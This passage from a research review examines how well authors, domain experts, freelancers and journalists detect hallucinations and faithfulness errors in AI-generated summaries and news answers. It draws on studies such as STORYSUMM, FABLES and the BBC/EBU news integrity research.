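The researchers count only the first five rows as faithfulness errors, and these also total 104. This report also counts claims about a story's meaning that the story doesn't support as hallucinations, which brings the number the writers marked to 208. GPT-4 produced 34 of them, about 1.5 per summary.

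Llama 2's many errors about characters probably came from how it handled long stories. When it combined the summaries of separate parts, it sometimes merged two characters or split one in two.

The table leaves out most omissions because the writers couldn't highlight something missing from a summary and could only mention it in a comment. In one story, the narrator desperately needs money because a medical crisis has put her in debt, but Claude's summary didn't mention the debt.

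### What the stories only implied

Many of the errors concerned things the stories implied but did not state. One narrator reaches a summit, where "The cold settled into me". The writer meant this to imply that the narrator died there, but the summary said the narrator decided to stay. In another story, the narrator remarks that a man called Arkady looked nice and that their own cheeks felt warm, but Claude missed the attraction. A third summary said a character had a difficult relationship with their mother, but the two were close, and the difficulty was that the mother had almost died of cancer.

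The writers also knew which of their narrators to distrust. One narrator says he wants a "small, normal life", then says that a girl he has met is just like him and loves travelling. GPT-4's summary stated that both wanted a simple life. The story contains no evidence that she does, and it gives readers reason to doubt that he does. Ten of the 25 stories had an unreliable narrator, and all three models scored lower on average on those ten. The gap was 0.40 points for Claude, 0.17 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for Llama 2. These differences are small given how few stories there were.

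Most of these errors are distortions. A reader who looked only for invented events would have trouble catching the error about the summit, because the narrator does stay there. The author knows the line's purpose and can object at once. A careful stranger might reach the same conclusion, but only after reading the rest of the story.

The writers took five to ten minutes to review the summaries of one story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read the story and review its summaries. A story's three summaries together averaged almost 1,400 words, which takes about six minutes to read at an ordinary pace. That left little time to reread the story, so the writers probably gave most of their ratings from memory.

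### Errors in summaries with the top rating

When the writers checked summaries passage by passage, they marked an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in those they had already rated 4 for faithfulness, meaning that everything was correct. Summaries rated 3, meaning mostly faithful, had almost the same average, 0.87. Lower ratings did correspond to more errors, with an average of 1.32 in summaries rated 2 and 3.33 in those rated 1.

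The writers may have missed these errors on a first reading, or noticed some and considered them too small to affect the rating. The highlighter and list of error types may also have led them to mark sentences that were fine, in which case some of the errors behind the 0.89 average are false alarms. The figures don't show which of these explanations is right. The sample is also small. At most 20 summaries had the top rating, so the average comes from no more than 18 errors, and a few bad summaries could account for most of them.

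Still, the result is a good reason to distrust an author's overall impression. An author who reads through an answer and judges it correct is doing roughly what these writers did when they gave a 4. Marking claims one by one, as in the beekeeper's procedure, takes longer but would probably reveal more errors.

The ratings for analysis had the same problem. Summaries rated 4 for analysis contained an average of 1.22 unsupported interpretations. The researchers suspect that the writers were impressed that the models could analyse a story at all, and one writer called a summary "Very clever". These writers seem to have been too generous, at least at first, whereas Nelson suspected authors of being too harsh on machine-written summaries of their work.

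### Writers and models as judges

The researchers also gave GPT-4 and Claude each story with its summaries and asked them the same four questions. Claude gave 85% of the summaries the top rating for faithfulness, while the writers gave it to 27%. GPT-4 gave the top rating to 64% of its own summaries, and the writers gave it to 44% of them.

A lenient judge can still be useful if it gives better summaries higher scores. To test this, the researchers measured the correlation between each model's faithfulness scores and the writers' ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.37 for GPT-4 and 0.05 for Claude, so GPT-4's scores were a weak guide to the writers' opinions and Claude's were almost no guide.

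The comparison treats the writers' ratings as correct. If the errors they marked later were real, some of their top ratings were too high, and Claude's scores were even less accurate than the comparison suggests. Both models used as judges are long out of date, so their scores are poor evidence of how well a current model would check a summary.

### What the author meant and what the text supports

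An author may mean something that isn't in the text. If a writer intends the narrator to die but no reader could tell this from the story, the writer will mark "the narrator survived" as an error in a summary, even though it matches the text. An author may also accept a guess in a summary because it matches what they meant, although nothing in the text supports it.

The questionnaire in *Reading Subtext* covered both faithfulness to the story and the writer's intention. The faithfulness question was about the story, but the top rating for analysis was for summaries that touched on themes "that you hoped to communicate as the writer". Some comments were also about intention. One writer objected to a summary of an ending: "The ending of contentment is supposed to be contemplation." The writer is the authority on what the ending was supposed to be, but another reader might honestly have found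 contentment in it.

Some writers learned something about their own stories from the summaries. One said that a summary contained analysis "that even I—the writer—hadn't done", which suggests that a reading can fit a story even if the writer didn't intend it. Another was glad to have read a summary because it showed that "some minor characters are more flat than I want".

Readers who don't know what the author intended often disagree about what a story supports. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 32 stories by amateur writers on Reddit. One summary mentioned aliens where the story had only a "strange figure". Many readers accept this as a reasonable inference, while others point out that it isn't stated in the story. Three readers judged whether individual claims in such summaries were faithful. All three agreed on 73% of the claims written by models and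 76% of those written by graduate students. The difference was not statistically significant, so the disagreement isn't limited to machine-written summaries.

The researchers sorted the disputed claims into four types:

- The summary uses a word whose meaning only partly overlaps with the story's.
- It assumes a minor detail that the story doesn't state.
- It skips a step in how one event led to another.
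- It spells out something that the story deliberately leaves open or only implies.

An author has an advantage with the last type, because only the author knows for certain whether the vagueness was deliberate. That type was the least common of the four, and anyone with the story can check the most common one, vague or misleading wording. Staying closer to the text can often repair a claim, for example by replacing "aliens" with "strange figures". When a model rewrote claims this way, the share on which all three readers agreed rose from 36% to 57%.

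Personal notes contain fewer deliberate hints than fiction, but people who write for themselves still leave a lot unsaid. If the beekeeper wrote "maybe" about the syrup but was sure it had worked, the claim that syrup revived hive 2 would match her opinion but not her notes. Whether that claim is an error depends on whether she asked the software to report her notes or her opinion.

### What the study leaves open

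Nobody else rated the same summaries, so the study can't show that authors catch more errors than other readers. Three researchers sorted a sample of 60 faithfulness errors into the five categories, with moderate agreement, but they were testing the categories on errors that somebody had already found.

The study also doesn't measure what share of the errors the writers caught, because the researchers planted no errors and had no independent list of the real ones. Any error a writer overlooked is missing from the data. A second group of readers would have helped, but wouldn't have guaranteed a complete list. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) found that several readers can agree that a summary is faithful and still miss errors that are obvious once pointed out.

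The sample is also small and uneven. Four people wrote 20 of the 25 stories, so the percentages partly reflect how strict those four were. All nine writers knew from the consent form that they were judging AI work. They had also agreed to let researchers run their unpublished stories through companies' models, so writers who hated the idea presumably didn't take part.

### Authors as judges of newer models

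*Reading Subtext* tested models from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with those of 2026. Young (2026) reports in *Can AI Understand Literature?* that Melanie Subbiah described even the best model as "essentially a coin flip" for reliable analysis of a given story when Columbia publicised the study's best paper award in March 2026. That is a fair description of GPT-4 in 2023, but it shouldn't be used as an estimate for a current model.

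A test that The Washington Post published in May 2025 suggests that things changed quickly. Five chatbots answered 115 questions about a novel, medical research, legal agreements and speeches by Donald Trump. The judges included the novelist and the scientists who wrote the research reports, according to OODA Loop's *5 AI bots took our tough reading test. One was smartest*. Claude, by then in version 3.7, was the only chatbot that didn't hallucinate. No chatbot scored above 70% overall, according to Erickson's *Which AI Bot Reads Best?*, but the score also covered analysis and advice, such as improvements to a contract. The published scores come from a mixed panel, so they can't show whether the writers noticed anything the other experts missed.

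The most extensive evidence comes from peer review. AAAI, a large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report survey responses from the papers' authors (575 about AI reviews) and from the committee members who judged the papers (1,434). A review also offers criticism, but much of it consists of claims about the paper, and the authors know whether those are right.

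Respondents preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors in the papers. But they also scored 0.22 points higher for being likely to contain technical errors of their own, and some respondents said the AI had misread equations and tables. These differences were consistently larger among authors than among committee members.

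This survey is one of the few cases where authors and other knowledgeable readers answered the same questions about the same kind of AI text. It doesn't show whether authors are better at noticing a review's mistakes, because it recorded opinions and nobody checked how many mistakes the reviews contained. Authors also have a stake in the outcome, since a review can contribute to their paper's rejection, and those who chose to respond may not be typical. Authors knew which review came from AI and preferred it more strongly than the committee did, which is evidence against the idea that they reject anything a machine writes about their work.

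Hiding the source of the text addresses that bias more directly. In *Generative AI as a Tool for Environmental Health Research Translation*, one author of each of five papers rated summaries by a February 2023 version of ChatGPT without knowing that AI had written them. The average ratings were between 3 and 5, which the researchers considered good. The study covered only five papers and had no human-written summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether the authors would have given lower ratings if they had known.

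*AquiLLM* (2026), which evaluates a RAG system for scientific research, comes closer to the situation of someone with a collection of notes. Members of one research group asked the system questions and rated the faithfulness of its answers on a five-point scale, using reference answers they had agreed on. Each person rated only the answers from their own session, so no two people rated the same text, and a low rating could mean a bad answer or a strict rater. Checking against a reference answer also differs from checking the source, since the reference answer may omit claims that are in the documents.

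Catching some errors depends more on having the text than on having written it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists, apparently not the papers' authors, assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Five of their comments concern misquoted or invented text in reviews by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. One expert searched the paper and its supplement for a term used in a review and found it in neither. Another noticed that Gemini had compared sentences about two different parts of a process as if they described the same part. Someone unfamiliar with the paper could have discovered with a keyword search that the term was missing, but catching the second error probably took some understanding of the process.

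Writers can also miss errors in their own text when it quotes other people. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that 26 quotations in the book were faulty, although it had been through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He knew his book very well, but the quotations were supposed to be other people's words. Kara Swisher, one of the people quoted, could tell that hers was wrong just by reading it.

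Swisher can use her advantage only if somebody shows her the quotation. Elsevier never told Williams-Hoffman that it had added AI-written questions and answers to her paper, Times Higher Education reports. A colleague who studies bushfires complained about similar mistakes in an AI summary of his own paper, and the journal's editorial department didn't reply. Nelson suggested that the ACM let authors edit the summaries of their papers, as on a wiki, but he noted that one of the society's journals began in 1954 and that many authors in its back catalogue can't be reached.

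## Comparing readers who know a source well with readers who do not

Subbiah and colleagues had no comparison group for the nine fiction writers who judged summaries of their own unpublished stories. In two other experiments, several groups of readers were given the same texts. One experiment used summaries of short stories, and the other used answers in the style of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Neither tested an author, so both provide only indirect evidence about authors.

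### Online workers, freelancers and researchers

For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah and colleagues had three language models each summarise 32 Reddit stories, producing 96 summaries. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* later used the same stories. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139, so a reader could compare them in a few minutes. The models were early versions of GPT and Claude and are long out of date.

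The researchers first compared workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, with workers from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Four people from each site judged whether each summary was faithful to its story, and a summary passed if at least three of the four approved it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the Upwork freelancers 64%. The researchers did the same task and passed 45%.

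These percentages seem to come from only 33 of the 96 summaries, those by the older models. The paper's detailed results give the 64% and the 45% for that subset, and all three percentages match whole counts out of 33 (32, 21 and 15). The researchers passed 55% of all 96 summaries. Of the 33, the researchers eventually concluded that 25 contained an error. The Mechanical Turk workers flagged only one summary, so they caught at most one of the 25, while the freelancers caught 12 (48%) and the researchers 18 (72%).

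Knowledge of the source can't explain these differences, because nobody in the three groups had written the stories and everyone had the text to check against. The paper calls the researchers experts, but their expertise was in faithfulness research. They count here as trained checkers, and they knew no more about the stories than the freelancers did.

Effort probably explains part of the gap. The fastest way to finish is to approve every summary. Subbiah and colleagues, who describe themselves as motivated to label carefully, cite earlier research that found a dramatic decline in the quality of work on Mechanical Turk. Authors usually care whether a summary misrepresents them, so they might do better than strangers even if they remembered nothing about the source.

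### Errors that one group caught and another missed

Subbiah and colleagues then had three Upwork freelancers check all 96 summaries sentence by sentence. Each freelancer had passed a trial exercise and earned $100 for the work. They had to explain every objection, and a summary failed if at least two of them objected to the same sentence. Separately, three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole. At first, all three agreed on only 46% of the labels, and they discussed the rest until they agreed. This took about ten hours.

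The freelancers failed 35 summaries and the researchers failed 43, including 24 that both groups failed. The researchers found 19 faulty summaries that the freelancers had passed, and missed 11 that the freelancers had caught.

The errors that everyone caught tended to be about the main events of a story, while those that some readers missed were often about small details or twists of meaning. In one story, a man prepares a Valentine's dinner and keeps repeating "Her heart was mine". He then kills his guest and eats her heart, as he has done to a different woman every year. The freelancers accepted a summary that said he dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. The opening of the story makes the same misreading easy, though the mistake is obvious once someone points it out.

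Two separate lists also make it possible to estimate how many faulty summaries both groups missed. The freelancers caught 24 of the 43 summaries on the researchers' list, or 56%. If they caught the same share of all the faulty summaries, the total would be

35 × 43 ÷ 24 ≈ 63

which is nine more than the 54 that the two groups found between them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The estimate is probably too low, because obvious errors tend to appear on both lists and make the overlap larger. The beekeeper could use this method if she and a friend checked the same answers separately.

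A third group, made up of three new freelancers, read several possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested for each summary before giving their verdicts. They judged 65 summaries faulty. The researchers reviewed the objections and rejected those to 15 summaries. The remaining 50 included six that neither of the other groups had caught, which brought the total to 60 faulty summaries out of 96.

| Readers | Faulty summaries caught (of 60) | Detection rate | Sound summaries wrongly failed (of 36) |
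|---|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 58% | 0 |
| Three researchers, after discussion | 43 | 72% | 0 |
| Three freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 83% | 15 |

The zeros in the last column result from how the researchers drew up the final list. They included every summary that they or the unaided freelancers had failed, so neither group could have a false alarm. The freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions had a false alarm rate of 42%. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to name a possible error even if it found none, and some of its bad suggestions were persuasive. One was that the narrator of a story was not a victim of a curse, because the curse was aimed at her father. The freelancers accepted this, although the narrator says that she was cursed too.

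The paper's best-known comparison uses a narrower set of 21 summaries, whose errors had been caught by two of the three unaided freelancers and missed by the other. The researchers caught 11 of these (52%), and the freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions caught 16 (76%). These were different people, so the figures don't show how much the suggestions would have helped the researchers. Other kinds of help could do harm. On the 33 older summaries, freelancers who first read a critique by Claude caught nine of the 25 faulty ones, while freelancers with no help caught 12.

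The newer models' errors were also harder to catch. Of the faulty summaries that the unaided freelancers found, all three freelancers caught the error in nine of the 15 by older models but only five of the 20 by newer ones. If this trend has continued, readers will catch errors in current models' summaries less often than the table shows.

### Agreement is a poor guide to correctness

The three freelancers who worked sentence by sentence agreed with one another almost perfectly. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.85. The formula is

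kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

so readers who always agree have a kappa of 1, and readers who agree only as often as chance would predict have a kappa of 0. Researchers often treat labels with such a high kappa as correct. Yet these freelancers had missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries.

Readers also agree when they miss the same errors. Suppose three people read 100 sentences, of which five contain obvious errors and five contain subtle ones. If all three flag only the obvious errors, their kappa is 1 but their detection rate is 50%.

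Before discussion, the three researchers' labels had a kappa of only 0.27, which is about what one would expect given that all three agreed on 46% of the summaries. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so the average pair agreed on 0.46 + 0.54 ÷ 3 = 0.64 of the summaries. About half the summaries passed, so chance agreement is roughly 0.5 and the expected kappa is (0.64 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.28.

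It is easier to agree about a sentence than about a whole summary, so the two kappas are not strictly comparable. But the researchers disagreed far more than the freelancers and still caught more errors, probably in part because of the rules. If one researcher noticed something, the other two could look at it and change their minds, whereas an error that only one freelancer noticed didn't count.

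An incomplete list of errors can also make a bad checker look good. Subbiah and colleagues tested an automatic method in which one model split each summary into claims and GPT-4 checked them. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries it rejected and the share of sound ones it accepted. Against the unaided freelancers' labels, the method scored 67% and the researchers 69%, so it seemed almost as good as trained checkers. Against the final list, it scored 65% and the researchers 86%. The final list favours the researchers because it treats all their objections as correct, but they would still have had a clear lead if several of those objections had been false alarms.

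Some disagreements came from ambiguous claims rather than carelessness. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah and colleagues judged most of the unfaithful claims in these summaries to be ambiguous as well. They had Claude write clear versions of ambiguous claims and ambiguous versions of clear ones. Three readers all agreed on 56% of the clear claims and 27% of the ambiguous ones. Some errors that a careful reader seemed to miss may therefore have been claims the reader understood differently.

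Knowing the subject does not prevent shared mistakes either. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, point out that agreement between readers cannot reveal blind spots they all share. They tested PhD-level researchers who had published in the field, using hidden claims whose correct labels were already known. The researchers checked claims from long AI-written research reports on questions they had proposed themselves, and they could choose the reports they felt most confident about. They labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

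That figure is worse than it sounds, because four in five of the hidden claims were false. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80%. If any objection to a false claim counted as correct, then

0.608 = 0.8d + 0.2(1 − f)

where d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. With no false alarms, the specialists caught 51% of the false claims, and even if they rejected every true claim, they caught only 76%.

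The specialists did much better when an AI system checked the same claims and, where it disagreed with the existing label, submitted evidence for them to assess. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. By the same formula, the detection rate was then at least 89%, but the false alarm rate could have been as high as 46%, because the test had so few true claims that false alarms had little effect on accuracy.

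Huang and colleagues tested factual accuracy against the research literature and had no group of lay readers. Their result shows that domain experts can miss many errors in their own field, but it doesn't show whether lay readers would have missed more.

### Picking out Daniel Dennett's answers

A reader who knows an author's work might notice when a model attributes something to the author that they would never have written. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested a related ability. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further training on the works of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting one answer from Dennett and four from the model for each question, without selecting the model's best answers. The 425 participants tried to pick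 Dennett's answer out of the five, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, and the 98 ordinary participants were close to chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

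Some of the experts' correct choices must have been lucky guesses. If an expert recognises the answer with probability k and otherwise picks one of the five at random, then

0.51 = k + (1 − k) ÷ 5

which makes k about 0.39. On this simple model, the experts truly recognised Dennett's answer about two times in five.

Familiarity with philosophy seems to have helped a good deal, while special knowledge of Dennett added little. But the comparison is rough, because philosophy blog readers who volunteer for such a test may well have read Dennett, and with only 25 experts, the study could have missed a modest advantage.

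Recognising an author's answer is also a different task from finding a false claim. The participants knew that exactly one of the five answers was real, and they could compare all five. The beekeeper sees one answer and doesn't know how many errors it contains, if any. A participant could also succeed without judging any claim, for example by noticing a phrase Dennett liked.

An expert can succeed at one of the two tasks and fail at the other. If GPT-3 gave an accurate account of Dennett's views, an expert who picked its answer as Dennett's would be wrong about who wrote it, but would not have accepted a false claim. An expert might also correctly reject an answer because it sounded nothing like Dennett, even though every claim in it matched his books. The experts also had no source passage to check the answers against, since Dennett wrote his answers for the study.

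The result is more relevant to invented quotations, because the experts on Dennett had to decide whether answers were his, much as the beekeeper has to decide whether "winter is won in September" is hers. If those experts could not reliably tell his answers from GPT-3's, an editor who knows an author's work well should not rely on their sense of the author's style to catch a quotation fabricated by a much better model. Dennett himself would presumably have recognised answers he had just written, so a fair test of an author would have to wait until the author had forgotten the exact words.

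### Readers who had already finished the book

Someone can know a source well without having written it. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people on Upwork who said they had read recently published books for pleasure. The researchers bought electronic copies of 26 of these books, almost all novels, and had five language models summarise each one. They used GPT-4 to split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations from the book.

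The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words. Paying people to read them all from scratch would have been too expensive, so the most certain benefit of using people who had already read them was the time saved. Even so, checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours on average and paid $200. Readers could scroll through the book and search it for keywords, but they were told that they shouldn't need to reread it for most claims.

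Prior reading was most useful for claims that no single passage could settle. One reader had trouble finding quotations to support claims about a book's themes, but was "able to tell right away whether the claim was true or false". Kim and colleagues analysed 205 unfaithful claims and found that half required indirect reasoning to refute, while a direct statement in the book contradicted only 37%. One summary of the novel *Yellowface* said that a character's mother discovers a theft and confronts the thief. The reader who checked it objected that this never happens. Someone who has read the book can recognise the error immediately, but someone searching the text without having read it would have to check every scene in which the mother appears.

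An experiment with language models suggests that the readers knew more than their quotations conveyed. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to check claims about seven of the books. They measured how well it identified unfaithful claims with an F1 score, which is high only if a checker finds most of the errors and most of its flags are right:

F1 = 2 × detection rate × precision ÷ (detection rate + precision)

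Precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrong, was 0.17 when the model had no text from the book, 0.26 when it had the readers' quotations and 0.39 when it had the whole book. The readers' quotations often used pronouns or lacked the context a newcomer would need. A current model would surely score higher, but a colleague who receives only a few extracts from someone's notes faces the same difficulty.

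The readers also complained of missing information in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the best of the five models on this measure, and in 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They objected when a summary gave too much space to the end of a book. A reader needs some idea of the whole source to judge what a summary should have included.

Readers sometimes relied on knowledge from outside the book when labeling claims. One summary called *Wildfire* the first book in its series, and the reader marked this as unfaithful because it is the second, while noting that this fact isn't in the book. If the summary had correctly called it the second, the same reader might have accepted the claim, just as the beekeeper might accept the claim about bees clustering.

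For two of the books, Kim and colleagues found a second reader. On the 115 claims that both readers labelled, they agreed 91.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. The kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because most claims were faithful, so two readers who mostly answered "faithful" would often agree by chance, about 77% of the time according to these figures. The researchers also compared the first and last summaries that five readers had checked and found 46 claims with the same meaning in both. The readers gave each of these claims the same label both times. This rules out random answering, but a reader who misremembers a scene will probably misremember it both times.

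Kim and colleagues didn't plant errors or ask people who hadn't read the books to check the same claims. So their study can't show how many more errors people catch when they have read the book, or how many they miss because they trust their memory instead of searching the text.

### The comparison still to be made

*STORYSUMM* isolates the effects of practice and effort, since its researchers and freelancers had equal access to the stories and had written none of them. The Dennett study comes closest to isolating familiarity with an author's work, but it measured whether people could identify the author. Huang and colleagues tested readers who knew the subject, and Kim and colleagues tested readers who knew the source, but neither study included readers without that knowledge.

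The research lacks an experiment in which authors, people who have read the authors' notes, domain experts and trained checkers all look for known errors in the same answers. Each group would need to check some answers against the notes, and the groups that already knew the notes would also need to check others from memory. Otherwise the experiment might compare an author working from memory with a stranger who has the notes open, and we would learn little about either.

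Such an experiment would need a large number of errors. Suppose authors catch 80% of them and trained checkers 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would have to see about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

wrong claims. If one claim in ten is wrong, that means reading almost 800 claims per group. Researchers could plant errors to reduce the reading, at the risk of making them too obvious. They would also need many authors, because one author's good or bad memory would affect every answer about that author's notes, and each author would need strangers willing to work through somebody else's notes.

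## Journalists check answers based on their own newsroom's reporting

A journalist who checks an AI answer based on their own newsroom's reporting may not have written the article it draws on, but probably knows the subject, has a fair idea of what the newsroom has published and can open the article. The BBC and other public broadcasters have had journalists rate more than 3,400 AI answers under these conditions. The broadcasters wanted to measure how reliable the assistants were, so their studies provide less evidence about how many errors the journalists caught.

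### The BBC's study of February 2025

In December 2024, the BBC put 100 questions about the news to four assistants: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The BBC asked the assistants to use BBC News sources where possible, according to *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025). It also lifted the block that normally keeps them off its websites. BBC journalists then rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, impartiality and several other criteria. The BBC's Pete Archer said these journalists were all experts in the topics of the questions (quoted in Owen, 2025).

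The journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers and some issue in about nine out of ten. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025). Eight quotations differed from the cited article or did not appear in it. The BBC put the error rate for quotations at 13%, which seems to be eight divided by the 62 answers that quoted the BBC. If some answers contained several quotations, fewer than 13% of the individual quotations were wrong.

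A specialist could have caught some of the errors from memory. Gemini wrote that the NHS recommends methods other than vaping to smokers who want to quit. The NHS does recommend vaping to them, as any health reporter would probably know. ChatGPT and Perplexity wrote that rises in the energy price cap applied to the whole UK, but they did not apply to Northern Ireland. A reader could have found this error by knowing the subject or by opening the BBC articles the assistants cited, which made the exception clear.

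### The study with 22 broadcasters

The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a larger study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. The organisers chose 30 core questions from those audiences had asked, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each broadcaster put them to the free versions of the same four assistants, and began each question by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, did this in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of answers and 23 × 30 × 4 = 2,760 possible answers in total.

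The assistants produced the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The organisers excluded refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody had time to rate, which left 2,709. A total of 271 journalists rated these answers, plus 353 to questions about local and national stories, without seeing which assistant had written them. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

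The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and some issue in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20%. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it, and about 40% had at least a minor one. The table gives the results for each assistant. Its column on facts leaves out problems with quotations, so the total there is 17% instead of 20%.

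| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations (where present) | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34% instead of 45%. Yet Gemini had the fewest significant problems with facts. Its main fault was that 42% of its answers gave no link to a specific page, which the study counted as a significant sourcing issue. These roughly 280 answers made up a third of all the sourcing issues in the study, and a reader can see that a link is missing without knowing the news. The figures for facts and quotations are therefore better evidence of what knowledgeable readers can catch.

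Journalists in the study judged factual accuracy separately from whether the cited sources supported the claims. One of Copilot's answers for CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, matched its source but was wrong. It said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, as the cited CBC story had correctly reported in 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024. Comparing the answer with that story would have made it seem correct, though a reader who followed the news could have spotted the error immediately.

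The journalists in the study found significant factual problems in 464 answers. In 288 of these (62%), the assistant had inaccurately reproduced reporting by the journalist's own broadcaster.

### What a reader needed to find each error

Along with the results, the BBC and the EBU published the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which sorts errors into 38 types. Eight concern factual accuracy, including wrong chronology, wrong causes and overly broad claims. Four concern quotations, 14 concern sourcing, and the rest cover missing context, opinions presented as facts, added opinions and general behaviour such as an overconfident tone. The toolkit uses "hallucination" for invented facts, sources or links and lists unfaithful use of a real source separately, so its definition is narrower than the one in this report.

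The types come from problems the journalists reported. They are a good guide to what knowledgeable readers notice, but they can't reflect errors that every reviewer missed.

Anyone who read the whole answer could see some of the errors. One Copilot answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS stated both that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on 21 April 2025.

Other errors took knowledge of the subject to catch. In an answer for Czech Radio, Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor permits it. Subject knowledge was especially useful for catching omissions. The Italian broadcaster Rai asked Copilot about the recovery of the *Bayesian*, a sunken superyacht. The answer didn't mention that a diver had died while preparing for the work, which had caused a long delay. Nothing in the answer would have prompted a reader unfamiliar with the story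 to look for a death, but Rai's reviewer knew the story and noticed the omission. This is good evidence that knowledgeable readers catch errors others would miss, although an unfamiliar reader who searched for recent news about the yacht might also have learned of the death.

The journalists could also recognise false claims about their own employers. Gemini described the Swedish broadcaster SVT as one of the critics who argued that Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, had undermined democratic institutions. SVT's reviewer called this "deeply troubling" because SVT had only reported other people's criticism. The beekeeper would object for the same reason if an answer presented Marta's doubts about thymol as the beekeeper's own. ChatGPT also wrote that ZDF, a German broadcaster, had no information about the World Cup. ZDF's staff knew that it did, just as an author may remember writing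 a note that the software failed to retrieve.

Errors of wording and timing were harder to recognise from memory. In an answer for RTVE, the Spanish broadcaster, ChatGPT wrote that Jordan Bardella, the leader of France's National Rally party, lacked "experience" as a possible presidential candidate. The source suggested that he lacked "preparation", and RTVE's reviewer called the difference "a very relevant nuance". Bardella was 29, so someone who followed French politics would have found a lack of experience plausible and would have needed the source to catch the error.

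The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union, had said that its members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 "with no mitigation". Perplexity misquoted her as saying that they could not withstand "drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000 "without any compensation". A reporter who knew how Graham speaks might have suspected the stiffer wording, but the sum and her position were right, so a reader would have had to look up the quotation to find the error. Two other quotations in the same answer appeared in none of the cited articles, and the reviewers couldn't find them anywhere else.

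A third error concerned Peter Sullivan, who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, they had begun the new investigation while the appeal was under way. The BBC's reviewer considered the error "materially unfair" to the police because it made them seem slower to act than they were. A reporter who had covered the case might have remembered the order of events, but anyone else would have had to open the article, because it sounds plausible that police would start a new investigation after an exoneration.

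A sentence can also mislead even when all its figures are correct. ChatGPT generated an answer for the Belgian broadcaster VRT stating that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. The source had counted 219 events, but researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. A climate specialist might have found 11% suspiciously low, but would have needed the source to learn that only 29 events had been investigated in detail.

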